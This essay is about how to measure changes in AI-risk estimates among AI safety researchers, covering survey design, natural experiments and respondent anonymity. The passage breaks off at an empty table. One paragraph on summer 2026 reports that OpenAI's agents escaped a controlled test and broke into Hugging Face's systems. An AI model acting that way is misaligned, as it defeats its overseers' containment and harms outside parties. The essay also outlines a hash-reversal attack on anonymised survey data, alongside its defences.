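A rational person could easily have produced this path, so it doesn't show that she was irrational. At the first step, for example, she may have faced evidence with a one-in-four chance of raising her estimate from 10% to 30% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to about 3.3%. Her expected estimate was still 10%, and she happened to get the less likely result. Excess movement is 0.16 for a rise and about −0.053 for a fall, and these average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin could confidently call one person irrational from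 movement alone only in extreme cases. For a rational person starting at 10%, movement exceeds about 1.64 at most 5% of the time, even if she eventually learns the truth. Reaching 1.64 would take about 41 swings of 20 points each.

Across many people, good and bad luck should cancel out, so if the average excess is clearly above zero, the group's estimates are moving too much or moving predictably. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement across all the paths is at least 3, which would take 60 paths like the invented one.

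For people who start below 50%, a positive average excess mostly means that their estimates rose. If every cohort joined AI safety at 15% and reached 25% five years later, newcomers could predict the rise, and their failure to allow for it would be a warning sign, though it would not show which number was wrong. Carlsmith suspects he made this kind of mistake when he grew more worried about AI systems he had expected to see, and he generally trusts his later self more. But he notes that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't adopt in advance the estimate of danger they will have on the plane. Above 50%, the formula counts a rise as too little movement, so a study should also report the plain average change.

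Public statements are poor data for this test. Augenblick and Rabin show that when people choose when to speak, the equality still holds over a whole path if the researcher adds the final outcome to the end, but nobody can do that for extinction by 2100. If only the unlucky quarter in the example post their new estimate, the average excess is 0.16 even though everyone is rational. A panel with fixed survey dates largely avoids this problem if people don't drop out because of their answers. Forecasts of milestones with near deadlines also help because the outcome will soon be known. These forecasts have to be probabilities, such as the chance of AGI by 2030, because a median year has no fixed scale for judging whether a movement is large.

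Random errors in people's answers also raise the result. If each answer is typically ten points too high or too low, the errors add 0.02 to the excess at every step, or a third of the total for the invented path.

The test also treats the paths as independent, which they often aren't. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists several people who revised their timelines after the same METR report, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose 100 people at 10% all read one report with the odds above. One time in four, they all move to 30% together, and the test rejects rationality with very high confidence although nobody made a mistake. They could also all be wrong together. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that the benchmarks behind such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real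 research.

Excess movement wouldn't be peculiar to AI safety either. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. People who follow AI news regularly receive weak evidence. Zvi made the opposite complaint about those who revised their estimates after the METR report, saying they were "fixing their failure to update previously". To attribute excess movement to AI safety, a study would have to find more of it among members than among outsiders forecasting the same things.

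## Sudden events as natural experiments

When one report leads many forecasters to revise their estimates at once, their revisions are no longer independent evidence. But such an event has a date, so researchers can compare answers from before and after it. A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that does roughly what an experimenter would have done. The most useful ones here would change either who works in the field or what people know about AI, but not both.

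### Two kinds of shock

Suppose a donor who pays 30 of a field's 100 researchers goes bankrupt after a bad property deal. The bankruptcy is not evidence about AI, so it gives nobody a reason to revise their p(doom). The field's average p(doom) was 20%, and the 30 people who lose their jobs and leave averaged 10%. The average among the 70 who remain is about 24%, and the whole rise comes from selective exit.

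That result may not hold in ordinary years. Someone who resigns from a secure job is more likely to have lost faith in the work than someone who leaves because their salary stopped, who may be as worried about AI as ever.

Suppose a laboratory announces a surprising result on a Wednesday, and researchers survey the same 100 people on the Monday before and the Friday after. Hardly anyone joins or leaves a field within a week, so if their average risk estimate rises from 20% to 23%, people have changed their minds. A comparison group surveyed on the same days would show how much of the rise was a period effect. But the surveys would show only how members of the field react to news, which may be very different from how years among worried colleagues affect them.

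### FTX and ChatGPT

One event of each kind happened in November 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, which took away money that people in effective altruism were relying on and damaged the movement's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, which gave everyone new evidence about AI.

The 2022 EA Survey was already open when FTX collapsed. In December, Rethink Priorities added questions about the crisis, and 1,312 people answered them. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly, and 31% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Respondents also rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10 and recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November.

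The supplementary survey that asked about reasons for dissatisfaction ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, with 398 respondents. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that 39% had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged. About 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas, but only 4% had stopped working on any of its projects. The table shows how satisfaction changed in each comparison.

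| Comparison | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| December 2022, against people's memory of early November | −0.54 |
| All respondents, late 2023 against late 2022 (after the collapse) | −0.22 |
| The same people, late 2023 against late 2022 (after the collapse) | −0.41 |
| Late 2023, against people's memory of late 2022 | +0.27 |

People's recorded answers show that satisfaction fell during 2023, but their memories suggest that it rose. Among those whom Moss and colleagues could match across the two surveys, satisfaction averaged 7.4 after the collapse, but a year later the same people recalled it as 6.9. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of a lower point some weeks after the collapse, when more details had come out. The half-point gap is about as large as the fall that people recalled in December 2022, so the size of that fall is uncertain too.

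Among people who answered in both years, satisfaction fell by almost twice as much as the overall average. This could be because dissatisfied people stopped answering, which would hold the average up. But the margins of error are wide enough for the two falls to be equal, and the people who answered both times were more satisfied than other respondents in both years.

One reader of the results found another sign that the least satisfied people had stopped answering. If satisfaction was falling generally, ratings of 1 and 2 should have become more common between the two surveys, as ratings of 3 to 5 did, but they did not. Moss replied that so few people choose the lowest ratings that a sample of 398 can't support this argument. He is right that the sample is too small, but the suspicion is still reasonable, because Moss and colleagues themselves say that people who sharply reduced their engagement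 would presumably be much less likely to answer.

### Who was likely to leave

In December 2022, respondents who gave more priority to long-term causes, including AI risk, were less concerned about the crisis and less likely to say they would distance themselves from the movement. In *EA Survey 2022*, people who favoured long-term over near-term causes were more likely to expect to be involved in three years (a correlation of 0.29). These answers, like the earlier satisfaction figures, suggest that departures would have raised the average priority given to AI by those who stayed.

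It's less clear that the FTX collapse caused the departures, because Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between groups in how far satisfaction fell. The collapse may have sped up an ordinary pattern of departures.

FTX also wasn't a pure membership shock. A quarter of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about effective altruism's principles or philosophy. Someone who had based their estimate of AI risk partly on trust in the movement's leaders might have lowered it after losing that trust, even though the exchange's bankruptcy was not evidence about AI. ChatGPT wasn't a pure evidence shock either, because it also brought newcomers to the subject.

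### Why the two effects can't be separated

Rethink Priorities asked respondents about FTX in December, when ChatGPT was already available. The supplementary survey came a year later, after much more AI news and further scandals. Neither survey measures the effect of FTX alone, and both concern satisfaction and engagement rather than p(doom).

Even surveying the same people about AI risk before and after November 2022 would not have isolated the effect of ChatGPT. It would have removed the effects of people leaving and joining the group, but any change among those who stayed could still have come from ChatGPT, the collapse of FTX, or both.

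The two events also pushed the size of the movement in opposite directions. A commenter on the supplementary survey's results pointed out that the surge of public interest in AI should have helped the movement grow, yet its funds had fewer donors and its forum activity was flat or falling. If 300 people leave and 250 join, the total falls by only 50, even though 550 people have joined or left.

### Comparing answers within one survey

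Some people answered the 2022 survey before FTX collapsed, some between the collapse and ChatGPT's release, and some after both. If the groups were otherwise alike, comparing the first two groups' ratings of AI risk would isolate the effect of the collapse, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of ChatGPT's release.

Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2019), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, set out what such comparisons require. The event must be unexpected, because people who see it coming may change their views in advance or delay answering until it has happened. When each person answers must be as good as random, so that the early group shows what the late group would have said without the event. And nothing else that affects the answers, whether another event or an existing trend, may change at the same time.

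Muñoz and colleagues use the example of the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo on 7 January 2015, which happened during interviews for the European Social Survey. Among 1,867 respondents in France, those interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. But they were also younger, better educated and harder to reach. Muñoz and colleagues therefore kept only people interviewed within 20 days of the attack, which removed most of these differences but left about 300 people. After reweighting this sample and adjusting for region, they estimated an effect of 1.07 points.

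Other survey organisers face the same problem. In 18 of the 21 countries in that round of the European Social Survey, people who needed more contact attempts clearly tended to answer later. According to *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a UCLA thesis, the order in which organisers collect answers matters as much as whether the event was unexpected.

The EA Survey is hard to use as a natural experiment because respondents choose when to answer, and the most engaged tend to answer first. Suppose highly engaged people rate AI risk at 4.2 and others at 3.6. If the highly engaged are 70% of those who answer before ChatGPT's release and 40% of those who answer afterwards, the average falls from 4.02 to 3.84 without anyone changing their mind. If the release also raised everyone's rating by 0.18, the average would not change.

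Rethink Priorities addressed this by examining each level of engagement separately, and found that satisfaction fell at every level. That is a good check, but people at the same level may still differ in ways that affect when they answer. Muñoz and colleagues suggest also making the same comparison in a year without such an event. If late respondents to the 2020 EA Survey also rated AI risk lower than early ones, analysts could subtract that difference from the one in 2022. People may also have taken weeks to recognize ChatGPT's importance, in which case even a perfect comparison of answers from late November and December would understate its effect.

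### A METR update during LEAP's eighth wave

A purer case of sudden new evidence came in spring 2026. The monthly expert panel LEAP ran its eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of how long a task AI systems can complete, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest task a model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs, rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes.

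The panel had a fixed membership, and the update gave evidence about AI on the same measure that panellists were forecasting. The median expert expected that measure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, so the chart was already close to the December forecast in early May. The institute published results for the wave as a whole, but it could in principle compare answers given before and after 8 May.

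Very few people could have answered afterwards, because only a weekend and a Monday remained. For two separate groups, the earlier rule of thumb for the smallest detectable shift becomes

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Take the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8. If they had answered at a steady rate over the 22 days, about 216 would have answered before the update and 36 in the three days after it. With a standard deviation of 0.9 for individual changes in expected impact, the estimate used earlier, the comparison could detect a difference of about 0.45 levels. The experts' average had risen by only 0.20 in nine months, and one chart is unlikely to have moved people twice as far.

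Answers may have bunched before the deadline. If 80 people had answered in the last three days, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.34. But many of them would have needed a reminder, and those people may be busier than other respondents, work in different jobs or follow AI news less closely.

Unlike most surveys, LEAP has its members' earlier answers. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining the within-survey comparison with panel data. Suppose early respondents averaged 7.9 in Wave 1 and 8.1 in Wave 8, while late respondents averaged 7.6 and 7.8. From Wave 8 alone, the update seems to have lowered expectations by 0.3. But both groups rose by 0.2 from Wave 1, so the apparent effect disappears once each group's first answer is subtracted. This removes lasting differences between the groups, but it doesn't help if late respondents'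 views were already changing at a different rate.

The update was also partly expected. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) dates Mythos Preview to 7 April, nearly two weeks before the wave opened. On the same day, Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026) predicted that METR would find it able to handle 16-hour tasks, up from about 12 hours for the previous leader. (These figures are longer because they are for 50% reliability.) Panellists who had read forecasts like this one may have adjusted their answers before METR published anything, and a comparison around 8 May would miss that part of the change.

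Other panellists may never have seen the update. The institute could check this with its own question, because the highest value reached by December can't be lower than the 3.1 hours already reached in May. Anyone who answered after 8 May with a lower forecast either hadn't seen the new chart or didn't believe it. If there were many such answers, the comparison would measure the effect of METR publishing the chart, which would be smaller than the effect of reading it.

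Wave 8 also didn't include a question about catastrophe, so it can't show whether the update changed anyone's p(doom).

### The events of summer 2026

The events of July to September 2026 concerned safety much more directly. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models again. A researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly in September over fears that AI could wipe out humanity.

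Polls of the American public come closest to measuring the effect. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. If the August sample was about the same size, chance would produce a three-point difference about one time in eight. The August poll also came after the breach, so the rise since then can't measure the public's first reaction to it.

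YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans rated AI risks as very serious. With differences that large, a small change in the political mix of respondents could look like a change of opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but that figure alone doesn't show that opinion changed.

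There seems to be no published survey in which AI safety researchers or machine-learning researchers answered the same question before and after these events. Individual statements don't replace such a survey. For example, The Straits Times also reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, but a single estimate doesn't show whether the summer's events changed his mind.

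However, two sets of answers from shortly before the events could serve as baselines. LEAP asked its question about catastrophe in May and June, and the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees in February. Repeating either survey would cover the summer, and LEAP could compare panellists who work on AI safety with its other experts.

Safety researchers won't necessarily change their estimates the most after a sudden event. Suppose AI agents break out of a test. A safety researcher with a p(doom) of 25% had thought such an incident 90% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 80% likely in a safe one, so her estimate rises only to about 27%. A machine-learning researcher with a p(doom) of 5% had thought it 40% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 10% likely in a safe one. The incident is much stronger evidence for him, and his estimate rises to about 17%. The gap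 between them falls from 20 points to 10 because the incident surprised him more. A survey of only safety researchers like her would show little effect.

Such a comparison becomes less informative with time. By early 2027, some people will have changed jobs, and the breach will be one of many influences on their estimates. A study that defines the field by company staff lists could also miscount resignations. If a researcher leaves a company because he fears for humanity but keeps working on AI safety elsewhere, the study would wrongly record that the field had lost one of its most worried members.

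## Anonymity when everyone knows everyone

Researchers have to link a person's answers from before and after she left a company to tell whether she also left the field. But a record detailed enough to show this may also let a former colleague recognise her. AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other, move between the same employers and apply to the same few funders. If they think colleagues, employers or funders could see their answers, some will decline to answer and others will give an estimate that won't get them into trouble.

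### How the existing surveys link answers

EA Survey respondents can choose whether to give an email address. In 2017, according to McGeoch and Hurford, the person who collected the answers removed identifying details before passing the answers to the analysts. The team also put the anonymised data from every year in a public online repository and promised a file that would link people's answers across years.

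The organisers changed this policy in 2020. *Please take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020) announced that CEA would receive all responses, including names and email addresses, unless people opted out, and that there would be no public data set. Rethink Priorities' *RP Surveys+* (2022) also says that the data "cannot be in the public domain".

This system is easy to run, and anyone who is nervous can keep their answers unlinked. But analysts could match only 16% of the 2015 respondents two years later, and people who give an email address may be those with the least to hide. Someone who hopes for a job at CEA or a place at one of its conferences also has a reason to be careful, even if nobody there looks up individual answers. One of the later surveys, described in *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment*, offered a small reward for being identifiable by letting people skip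 the demographic questions if they gave their email address.

The organisers of the February 2026 summit survey published overall figures and some unsigned comments, using answers from only the 59 attendees who consented. This gave respondents control over their answers but left the sample incomplete. Unsigned comments can still reveal who wrote them. One respondent wanted an AI slowdown or pause to have its own category, and other attendees may well know who argues for that.

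The expert panel LEAP is at the other extreme. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its panellists by name and pays them, so it can link each person's answers, send reminders and check whether someone has changed jobs. Panellists have to trust the institute with this information. They also explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. Removing names doesn't make such text anonymous, because a colleague might recognise a favourite example or turn of phrase.

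Who funds a panel could matter too. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the panel, as part of the funder's work on risks from advanced AI. A panellist who may apply to the funder for a grant could reasonably want a written promise that it won't see individual answers, though the grant doesn't mean it sees them.

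### How few facts identify a person

Suppose the summit's organisers had published each of the 59 sets of answers without a name, but with the person's employer, role and seniority. Six kinds of employer, four roles and three levels of seniority make 72 combinations, which is more than the number of people. If people fall into the combinations at random,

expected number of people alone = n × (1 − 1/c)^(n − 1)

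where n is the number of people and c the number of combinations. With 59 people and 72 combinations, about 26 people would be alone in theirs. Anyone who remembers that only one senior policy person from an AI company attended could look up her p(doom).

Merging the categories into three kinds of employer, two roles and two levels of seniority leaves 12 combinations, and the expected number of people with a unique combination falls below one. Privacy researchers call data k-anonymous if everyone shares their published characteristics with at least k − 1 others. K-anonymity doesn't always protect people's answers. If all five senior researchers from AI companies gave estimates below 10%, a colleague learns that each of them did so without knowing which record is whose.

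Published tables can include groups as small as one person. One such table shows how the politics of people who answered both the 2022 and 2024 EA Surveys changed. Of the 54 who began in the centre, one moved to the centre left. That is harmless in a movement of thousands, but the same table for p(doom) at a single organisation could let colleagues identify the person.

A series of answers over time is also much more distinctive than one answer. Suppose 59 people choose among ten equally popular values, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, so that each person shares their answer with about six others. In each of two later waves, half of the people repeat their previous answer, a quarter move up one value and a quarter move down one. Ignoring the ends of the scale, about 28 of the 59 would then have a unique series of answers. Someone who never changed has a 23% chance of having a unique series, and someone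 who moved up twice has a 70% chance. The people who changed their minds the most are therefore the most at risk of identification, and they are also the people a study of within-person change most needs to keep.

Public statements make it easier to identify participants in an anonymous file. If someone put the risk at 15% on a podcast in 2024 and 40% in an interview in 2026, a reader could search the file for the same two estimates. A reader who found them would also learn whatever else that person told the researchers, such as whether they are thinking of leaving their job.

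One way to keep people from identifying respondents is to publish the answers to each question separately. Readers of the blog Slate Star Codex raised the issue over its 2020 survey, which 8,043 people took. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), respondents could see that one person was 83 and that another answer was "Canada", but the order of the answers differed between questions, so nobody could tell whether the 83-year-old was Canadian. This protects people well, but it removes the links between a person's answers that a panel needs.

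Averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose a team of six reports an average p(doom) of 20%. One person leaves, and the remaining five report an average of 14%. If the five haven't changed their minds, the person who left must have answered 50%, because the six answers add up to 120 and the remaining five add up to 70. A study of selective exit would be especially likely to publish averages from both before and after a departure.

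### Reversing a hashed email address

Hurford and Barnett matched people by hashed email address to preserve their anonymity, and another analysis of the same survey describes the addresses as encrypted. Encryption is reversible by design, so whoever holds the key can recover the address. Hashing has no key. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, always gives the same string for the same text, and offers no practical way to calculate the text from the string. But there is a way round this, which *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* describes as "hashing guesses of the possible input". For a survey of AI safety researchers, it would work as follows:

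1. The attacker collects the email addresses of everyone who might have answered, from staff pages, conference lists and their own contacts.
2. They run each address through the same hash function. The common functions are public, and a laptop can hash thousands of addresses in less than a second.
3. They search the survey file for each result. A match shows whose answers they are looking at.

Sandnes (2021), in *CANDIDATE*, calls this a phonebook attack. The usual defence is a salt, a secret piece of text that the organisers add to each address before hashing it. An attacker who doesn't know the salt gets the wrong strings. The organisers have to use the same salt in every wave, or the same person's strings won't match. Somebody must therefore keep the salt for years, and the attack works again if it leaks.

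Sandnes's tool shortens each hash so that several people share the same ID, and he recommends about ten times as many possible IDs as participants. A study of 100 people would have 1,000 IDs. If the attacker has a phonebook of 500,000 names, about 500 of them share each ID, so a match is almost no evidence that a particular person took part. But AI safety is a small field, and if the attacker has a list of 1,000 safety researchers, each participant shares an ID with only about one other person on the list. Knowing that the participant works on policy would often be enough to choose between the two.

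### Other ways to link answers

**Self-generated codes** let researchers follow participants across waves without storing names or addresses. In every wave, participants answer the same few questions about facts that don't change, such as the first letter of their mother's name, their month of birth and how many older brothers they have. Their answers form a code, and researchers link questionnaires with the same code.

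Self-generated codes fail to link many people's questionnaires. *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data* (1984) reports that researchers could link 92% of school students' questionnaires after a month and 78% after a year. Sandnes cites a study of 745 people in which codes linked 75.2% of records correctly and 2.7% wrongly, and left 22.1% unmatched. Allowing one error in the code raised the match rate from 72% to 76% in *Design and application of Self-Generated Identification Codes (SGICs) for matching longitudinal data* (2016).

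*Challenges in Assigning Panel Data With Cryptographic Self-generated Codes* (Beckord, 2024) describes a much longer attempt, a 13-wave study of youth crime in the German city of Duisburg. The researchers linked 87.4% of the 2008 questionnaires to the previous year's, but only by comparing handwriting on every possible pair. Even when the codes and background details agreed exactly, 60 of 1,403 pairs came from different people. When the researchers allowed three errors in the code and required only some background details to agree, only 4 of 112 pairs were genuine. From 2006 onwards, 21.8% to 38.1% of each wave's participants could not be placed in the panel. An online survey of safety researchers would have no handwriting to compare.

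Wrong links do more damage than missing ones because each one records a change of mind that never happened. In the study of 745 people, about 3.5% of the linked pairs were wrong (2.7 / 77.9). The summit attendees' estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points, so the estimates of two attendees chosen at random would typically differ by about 34 points. If 3.5% of links joined two random attendees and nobody had changed their mind, the recorded changes would still have a standard deviation of more than 6 points.

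In a small field, few people will share a code by accident. *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program on Social-Emotional Competence* describes an American trial of a theatre programme against bullying that planned to use codes partly because they work better within small groups. But friends know each other's birthdays and may know how many brothers they have, so a colleague could reconstruct the code. Questions about obscure facts, such as the last digits of a childhood phone number, would be safer. Codes made from personal details may also not look anonymous, which *Developing and Validating a Novel Anonymous Method for Matching Longitudinal School-Based Data* warns could affect whether people take part and how well they answer.

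**A key held by a third party** keeps the names but separates them from the answers:

1. Someone outside the field, called the custodian, makes a list that pairs each participant's name with a random number.
2. The custodian sends each participant a personal survey link that contains the number.
3. The researchers receive the answers with the numbers but never see the names, while the custodian never sees the answers.
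4. After the last wave, the custodian destroys the list.

In the Australian student health survey described in *Reflections on the Development and Implementation of a University Student Health*, one custodian replaced the students' own codes with new ones and password-protected the conversion file. The Duisburg study collected addresses separately from the start, on a card independent of the questionnaire, so interviewers could visit people who hadn't replied without knowing what anyone had answered.

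Linking by name should also lose far fewer people than linking by code. *Linkage of Australian national registry data using a statistical linkage key* compared methods of matching the same 1,242 patients in two registries. Matching on full identifying details linked all of them, a coded key with the procedure date linked 96.8%, and non-identifying details linked 92.6%. None of the methods made a wrong match. Medical records are tidier than survey answers, so the gap would probably be larger for a panel.

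Participants could also keep their own numbers. *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* reports that researchers in Sierra Leone printed numbers on cards, and that 28 of 291 people had lost theirs after six months. The researchers had also written the names and numbers in an offline notebook. Such a list is the weak point of this approach because anyone who obtains it along with the answers can identify everybody. It would be best to choose a custodian for it, such as a university survey office, that neither employs nor funds people in the field.

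**Publishing only changes in estimates or broad bands** protects people whichever method links their answers. The researchers keep the exact numbers for their own analysis and release a coarser file, which might use four bands (below 5%, 5–20%, 20–50% and above 50%) and merge any group with fewer than five people.

Bands hide some real changes and exaggerate others. A person who moves from 6% to 19% appears not to have changed, while one who moves from 19% to 21% moves up a band. Publishing only the change avoids this but hides where each person started, so readers couldn't check for regression to the mean or convert the changes to log-odds. A rise of 40 points would also make a person easy to recognise. The coarse file is therefore better for checking that the published results look plausible than for new research, and outsiders who want to do more would have to ask the researchers to run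 the analysis for them.

### Whether anonymity makes people honest

This effort is worthwhile only if people answer more truthfully when nobody can identify them. People have reasons to shade their answers up or down. An employee of an AI safety group who privately thinks the risk is 1% may worry that colleagues will ask why she works there. An employee of an AI company who thinks it is 40% may worry about seeming disloyal or having to explain why he helps build the technology. The pressure on company employees may have weakened now that some company scientists publicly state high estimates.

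A constant distortion cancels out when researchers subtract one answer from another, but the distortion can change when people change employers. Suppose someone has privately put the risk at 15% for years. At an AI company she answers 5%, and after moving to a safety group she answers 25%. A panel would record a 20-point rise when she joined the safety group, although her view never changed. If she later leaves and feels free to say 15%, the panel would record a 10-point fall.

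Anonymity may not be enough to remove such distortions. In *Size of LGBT Population and Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found experimentally that people substantially under-reported both LGBT identity and anti-gay sentiment, even under anonymous and very private conditions. The parallel is useful because the pressures there also ran in opposite directions.

Some techniques hide each person's answer even from the researcher. In the item count technique, half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. In *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick found that this technique significantly lowered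 reported turnout in a national telephone survey, which suggests that some people falsely claim to have voted.

The technique needs a large sample. If 59 people are split into two groups and their counts have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated share has a standard error of about 26 percentage points. The technique also can't show whether any particular person has changed their mind.

With randomised response, respondents instead toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" came from the coin. If 70% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin, and the other 20% come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 40%. But Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried the technique in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys, and found that respondents were unable or unwilling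 to follow the instructions.

Complete anonymity can also make people's answers less accurate, as Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) found in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*. A likely reason is that people take less care over an answer when nobody could ever ask them about it. The paper also points out that a more embarrassing answer isn't necessarily a more accurate one, though researchers have often taken such answers from anonymous respondents as a sign of honesty.

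If people answered less carefully under anonymity, their p(doom) estimates would contain more measurement error. Suppose people's settled estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and their errors have a standard deviation of 10, which gives a reliability of 0.8. If anonymity raises the standard deviation of the errors to 15 points, reliability falls to 0.64. If most of the variation in recorded changes came from such errors, a study would then need 2.25 times as many people to detect the same average shift. Adding participants can make up for careless answers, though it can't correct for dishonest ones, and there may not be many more people in AI safety to recruit.

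A middle course is to keep the answers confidential, so that a custodian could trace them but colleagues, employers and funders could not. The custodian could then ask someone whose estimate went from 20% to 2% whether she had left out a zero. To test whether confidentiality is enough, researchers could give a random half of the panel a fully anonymous form in one wave and compare the two halves' average estimates. With 100 people in each half and the summit's standard deviation, they would be likely to detect a difference only if it was about 10 percentage points or more.

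## A study that could separate the explanations

Most of what a good study needs already exists. Training programmes keep lists of applicants, LEAP follows experts by name for years, and a custodian can store names separately from answers. No published study seems to have combined these for AI safety. A feasible version would survey people when they apply, follow them for three years whether or not they get in, and keep trying to reach those who leave.

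### Whom to enrol

Applicants to courses and fellowships, both admitted and rejected, would provide the baseline. The rejected applicants, especially those who narrowly missed a place, would show how much applicants' estimates change without the programme. Several programmes should take part, because one programme's applicants may be unusual.

**Current staff** of AI safety organisations joined too long ago for the study to get a baseline at entry, but their first answers can serve as a baseline for later departures. Including them also covers later career stages, which the study would miss if it only followed applicants for three years.

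Following machine-learning researchers outside AI safety, sampled from recent conference papers as in the AI Impacts surveys, would reveal period effects. They are a poor match for applicants, who are probably younger and already interested in the subject. But a few of them will move into AI safety during the study, which would then have their estimates from long before they applied.

### What to ask, and when

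Everyone would answer the core question in two wordings, always in the same order. One would be the general AI Impacts wording, because thousands of outsiders have already answered it. The other would cover only extinction before 2100. A rise in both answers would be better evidence of a change of mind than a rise in one. A rise in only the general answer would suggest that the person has become more worried about disempowerment.

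Participants would also give the probability that advanced AI will exist by two fixed dates, because shorter timelines can raise a p(doom) by themselves. Finally, they would choose what had most influenced their view since the last survey from a list that includes arguments, events, colleagues and "I read the question differently". People are often wrong about their own reasons, but the last option could identify some cases where only their reading of the question had changed.

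Applicants would take the survey when they apply, again a few weeks later to measure noise, and then after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. The early surveys are closer together because newcomers seem to change their minds most when they first meet the arguments.

### Finding people who leave

A study that contacts people at their work address will lose those who change jobs, so it should ask for personal contact details and, like the Health and Retirement Study, for a friend or relative who can help find them.

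In *Reducing attrition in phone-based panel surveys*, Alrababah, Casalis and colleagues (2025) followed 3,003 Syrian refugees in Lebanon, many of whom moved often and changed phone numbers. After four and a half years, 63% still took part. Interviewers reached 27% of the final respondents on a different number from the one recorded at the start. They called each person up to ten times before trying relatives and friends, though most of the gain came from the first three or four calls.

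The largest loss of participants came between the first and second interviews, partly because about 14% of the original sample had given invalid or wrong phone numbers. Alrababah and colleagues think they could have avoided some of this loss by having each person message the interviewer during the first interview. An online study could similarly ask people to reply to a test email before they finish the form.

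Wagner and colleagues report that asking people whether they plan to move house predicts who will be hard to find later. A study of AI risk estimates could similarly ask participants how likely they think they are to be working on AI safety in a year, and make more effort to stay in touch with those who doubt it. Anyone who stops answering could get a one-minute version with only the core question and "Do you still work on AI safety?"

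### A fresh sample each year

A rotating panel enrolls participants in groups that start at different times, so one group gives its first answers while an earlier group gives its second or third. *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change* (Smith and Son, 2010) describes how the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, adopted this design. Each round includes a new sample, with a target of 2,000 people, and repeat interviews with the two previous samples. If the AI safety study enrolled new applicants every year, researchers could see whether the 2029 applicants arrived more worried than those of 2027.

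Researchers can also learn about people who dropped out by questioning new people at a later wave, known as a refreshment sample. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2001) showed that such a sample lets researchers estimate how dropping out depends on the answers that the missing people never gave.

The fresh sample has to come from the same population as the original one. Carrillo and Karr (2011), in *Combining Cohorts in Longitudinal Surveys*, point out that the method assumes the population's composition doesn't change, which wasn't true of the American survey of doctorate holders they studied. It isn't true of AI safety either, because new people join every year. The study could solve this by holding back a random group of each year's applicants, with their permission, and first asking for their p(doom) a year later.

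Suppose the study enrols 400 applicants and counts those who give a p(doom) of at least 10% as worried. At the start, 200 are worried. A year later 240 answer again. Among them, the number worried has risen from 140 (58%) to 168 (70%), an apparent rise of 12 points. But 55% of the held-back applicants are worried when they answer for the first time. If they represent everyone who applied, 220 of the original 400 are now worried. The true rise is then 5 points, and only 52 of the 160 people who didn't answer again are worried.

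This calculation doesn't show which of the missing people changed their minds. The researchers know that 60 of them were worried at the start, that 100 were not, and that 52 are worried now. These three facts can't determine four unknown numbers, so they need an assumption. Hirano and colleagues let a person's chance of answering again depend on the first answer and on the second, but not on the particular combination of the two (in log-odds, the two effects simply add). With that assumption, only one set of numbers fits:

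| First answer | Second answer | Answered again | Missing (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
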